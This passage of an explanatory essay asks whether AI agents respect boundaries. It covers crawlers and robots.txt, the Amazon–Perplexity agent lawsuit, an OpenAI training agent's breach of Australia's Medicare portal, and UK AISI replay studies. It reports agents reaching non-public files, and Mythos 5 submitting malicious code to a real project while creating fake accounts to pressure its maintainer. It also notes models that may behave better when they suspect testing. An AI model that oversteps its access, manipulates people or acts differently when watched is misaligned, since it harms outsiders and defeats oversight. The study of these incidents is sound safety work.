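Search engines had good reason to comply, because they needed websites to let them in and websites wanted the visitors they sent. AI companies often have less to offer in return. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, estimated in mid-2025 that Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios probably overstate the difference, since Cloudflare couldn't count all the visitors who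 came from apps, but the difference could still weaken the old equilibrium.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt file on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Both results depend on bots identifying themselves honestly, so they may miss the worst offenders.

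Cloudflare ran a more direct test in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, used their robots.txt files to forbid all bots from fetching them, and then asked AI services about their contents. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, answered in detail, and Cloudflare concluded that it had used crawlers disguised as an ordinary browser. ChatGPT's crawler read the file and stopped. Perplexity disputed the finding, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's and that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it wasn't neutral either.

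Some crawlers never open robots.txt, so they never check for a boundary. Others read the file and fetch disallowed pages anyway, crossing a boundary they could recognize. In both cases the choice usually belongs to the engineers, since most crawlers are ordinary programs that do what someone wrote. Their behavior is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI can learn boundaries. It does show that making a rule explicit isn't enough to secure compliance, because robots.txt is about as explicit as a rule can be, and crawlers still ignore it when the companies running them would rather have the pages.

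Even this rule has unclear cases. According to Google's documentation, its tools generally ignore robots.txt when a user has asked for a page, and in December 2025 OpenAI changed its documentation to warn that the file may not apply to such requests. Even a machine that parsed the file perfectly would still have to find out whether fetching a page for a user counts as crawling.

American courts have given robots.txt little force of its own. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that the company hiQ probably didn't break the main federal law on computer access by collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. hiQ later lost on breach of contract. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the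 grass, which doesn't control access to the lawn. Ziff Davis's copyright infringement claims were separate.

European law gives robots.txt somewhat more weight. Copyright holders in the EU can use a machine-readable notice to reserve their work from commercial data mining, so a line in the file that may be only a request in the United States can be part of a legal reservation of rights in the EU. AI companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 also promised to follow robots.txt.

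### A customer's agent in Amazon's shop

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns whose permission an agent needs. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. If a customer logs in to her Amazon account and tells the assistant to buy a kettle, the assistant has her permission but not Amazon's.

Perplexity knew about the boundary in its dispute with Amazon, but denied that Amazon had the authority to impose it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it, and has argued that a user's agent should have the same permissions as the user.

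Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had.

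On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It avoided ranking the two permissions by asking who was accessing Amazon's computers. Its answer, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, was that the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool. If Perplexity doesn't access Amazon's computers, it doesn't need Amazon's authorization to do so. (The Institute had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law.)

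ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' description of how the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. They concluded that it can't operate wholly independently, because it relies on the user's direction as well as on those instructions.

In 2016, the same appeals court ruled against the company Power Ventures, which kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The different result may be partly because Power connected to Facebook from its own computers, while Comet runs on the customer's.

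In Searle's terms, the Ninth Circuit decided that the assistant's clicks count as the customer's. An observer couldn't have learned this from web traffic, because the clicks looked the same in March, when one court thought they were probably illegal, and in August, when another thought they were probably legal. Even an agent built to follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would have had to predict which court would prevail.

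According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no broader principle about AI agents. They sent the case back to the district court, and Amazon told Engadget that it remained confident and was evaluating its next steps. Under the court's reasoning, judges could rule differently on a more independent agent, such as one that decides a customer needs a kettle and orders it while she is asleep.

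### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into Medicare's statistics portal.

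The portal offers statistics to the public, but the agent also reached files that the public isn't supposed to see. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government also had no evidence that personal information had been accessed when it disclosed the breach in September.

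OpenAI discovered the breach only in August, when it reviewed past training and evaluation runs. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, puts the delay at 54 days. OpenAI then took about another month to notify Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for security tips, and staff first read the message the following day. On 28 September, the company apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorized ways. By November, the government planned to create an AI safety regulator and make AI companies report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

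Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports part of the cause. According to OpenAI, the breach happened while the company was training an internal model without the safeguards it applies to public products. So the agent was working on the real internet, but no customer was using it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had tried different techniques to get the information it was seeking.

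We can't tell from this whether the agent recognized the boundary. It may have assumed it was allowed to take anything the server would give it. It may have understood that the files were private and taken them anyway because they seemed useful for the task. Or it may never have considered whether it was allowed to take them. Its failure at the first agency doesn't settle the question, because an agent can treat a refusal as either a prohibition or a technical obstacle.

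The breach also fits more than one account of what the developers did wrong. Most people asked to look up spending figures would know without being told that the job didn't include reading a government server's internal files. If developers expect a model to learn such limits from human conduct and text, then either the model didn't learn this one, or it learned the limit but not the disposition to respect it. If developers have to state the limits, then either nobody stated this one clearly enough, or the agent ignored it. An investigator would need the agent's instructions and a record of its reasoning to decide between these explanations, and would ideally rerun the task with different instructions.

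### From incidents to rates

A single breach proves that agents can trespass, but estimating how often they do requires knowing how many times they could have trespassed and didn't. OpenAI told the Australian government that its review covered billions of runs. Dividing the number of known breaches by that total would give a tiny figure but not a meaningful rate, because most of those runs may have offered no opportunity to trespass and the review may have missed some breaches.

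In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models were capable of. Because the rate comes from a single challenge run under these conditions, it is not a good estimate for ordinary shopping or office tasks.

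The boundary in that test was a convention. OpenAI explained that AISI counted the actions of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the test range and the task didn't require them. An agent with open internet access can leave the range without meeting any physical barrier, so it has to understand where the evaluators meant the exercise to stop.

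Incidents of this kind also differ too much to add together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, points out that OpenAI's agents escaped containment in one earlier case, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected tests to the internet, and AISI allowed internet access on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

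### Telling a model that its target is real

The most serious of AISI's ten cases involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5. It submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. On the face of it, the model mistook real people for simulated ones, and correcting that mistake should have stopped it.

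Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated replays that couldn't affect anyone. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

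With about four additions, Mythos 5 called the attack harmful and out of bounds more than half the time when the researchers asked. But it still attacked in every observed run with all 16 additions. Ignorance of the facts therefore can't explain its conduct in the replays, since it could reach the right conclusion from the same summary.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts alone. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 additions, the model attacked in 3 runs out of 25. With such a small sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 31% is far below the previous result. The prohibition also appeared only in the model's summary of its own work, and the model might have obeyed an order from the user more often. Järviniemi and colleagues still find it worrying that the model sometimes ignored the prohibition,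 which seems right, because even one attack on a real person would be unacceptable.

A direct question makes a model think about harm, but a difficult task may not, so a model that can recognize a boundary may still cross it without considering it. Among the models that attacked in the replays, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%. In the other attacking runs, the model apparently had the information it needed to recognize the boundary but never used it.

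When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, its arguments were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it was not evidence either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task shaped its conclusions. They think this partly because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so a model could only be wrong by concluding otherwise. Two other findings are better evidence. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, and it called the maintainer simulated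 more often as it got further into the task, although the evidence didn't support this.

They also suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model learned what to say about the boundary but not to act on it reliably. They couldn't test this because they had no access to the details of the training.

Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

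To check whether the original scenario was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges, each with a permitted target and outsiders the model had no permission to attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
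|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly held back from attacking because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse if attacking became easier or the model became more capable. Counting only attacks would miss this and make GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally respectful of other people's boundaries. The evidence about motives is only indicative, because it comes from the models' own reasoning and many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

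The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret. These models raised the possibility that they were taking an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. If they behaved well because they thought someone was checking, they may behave differently when they think nobody is. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it believed that no real person was there. It was right, but its instructions still put the outsiders off limits.
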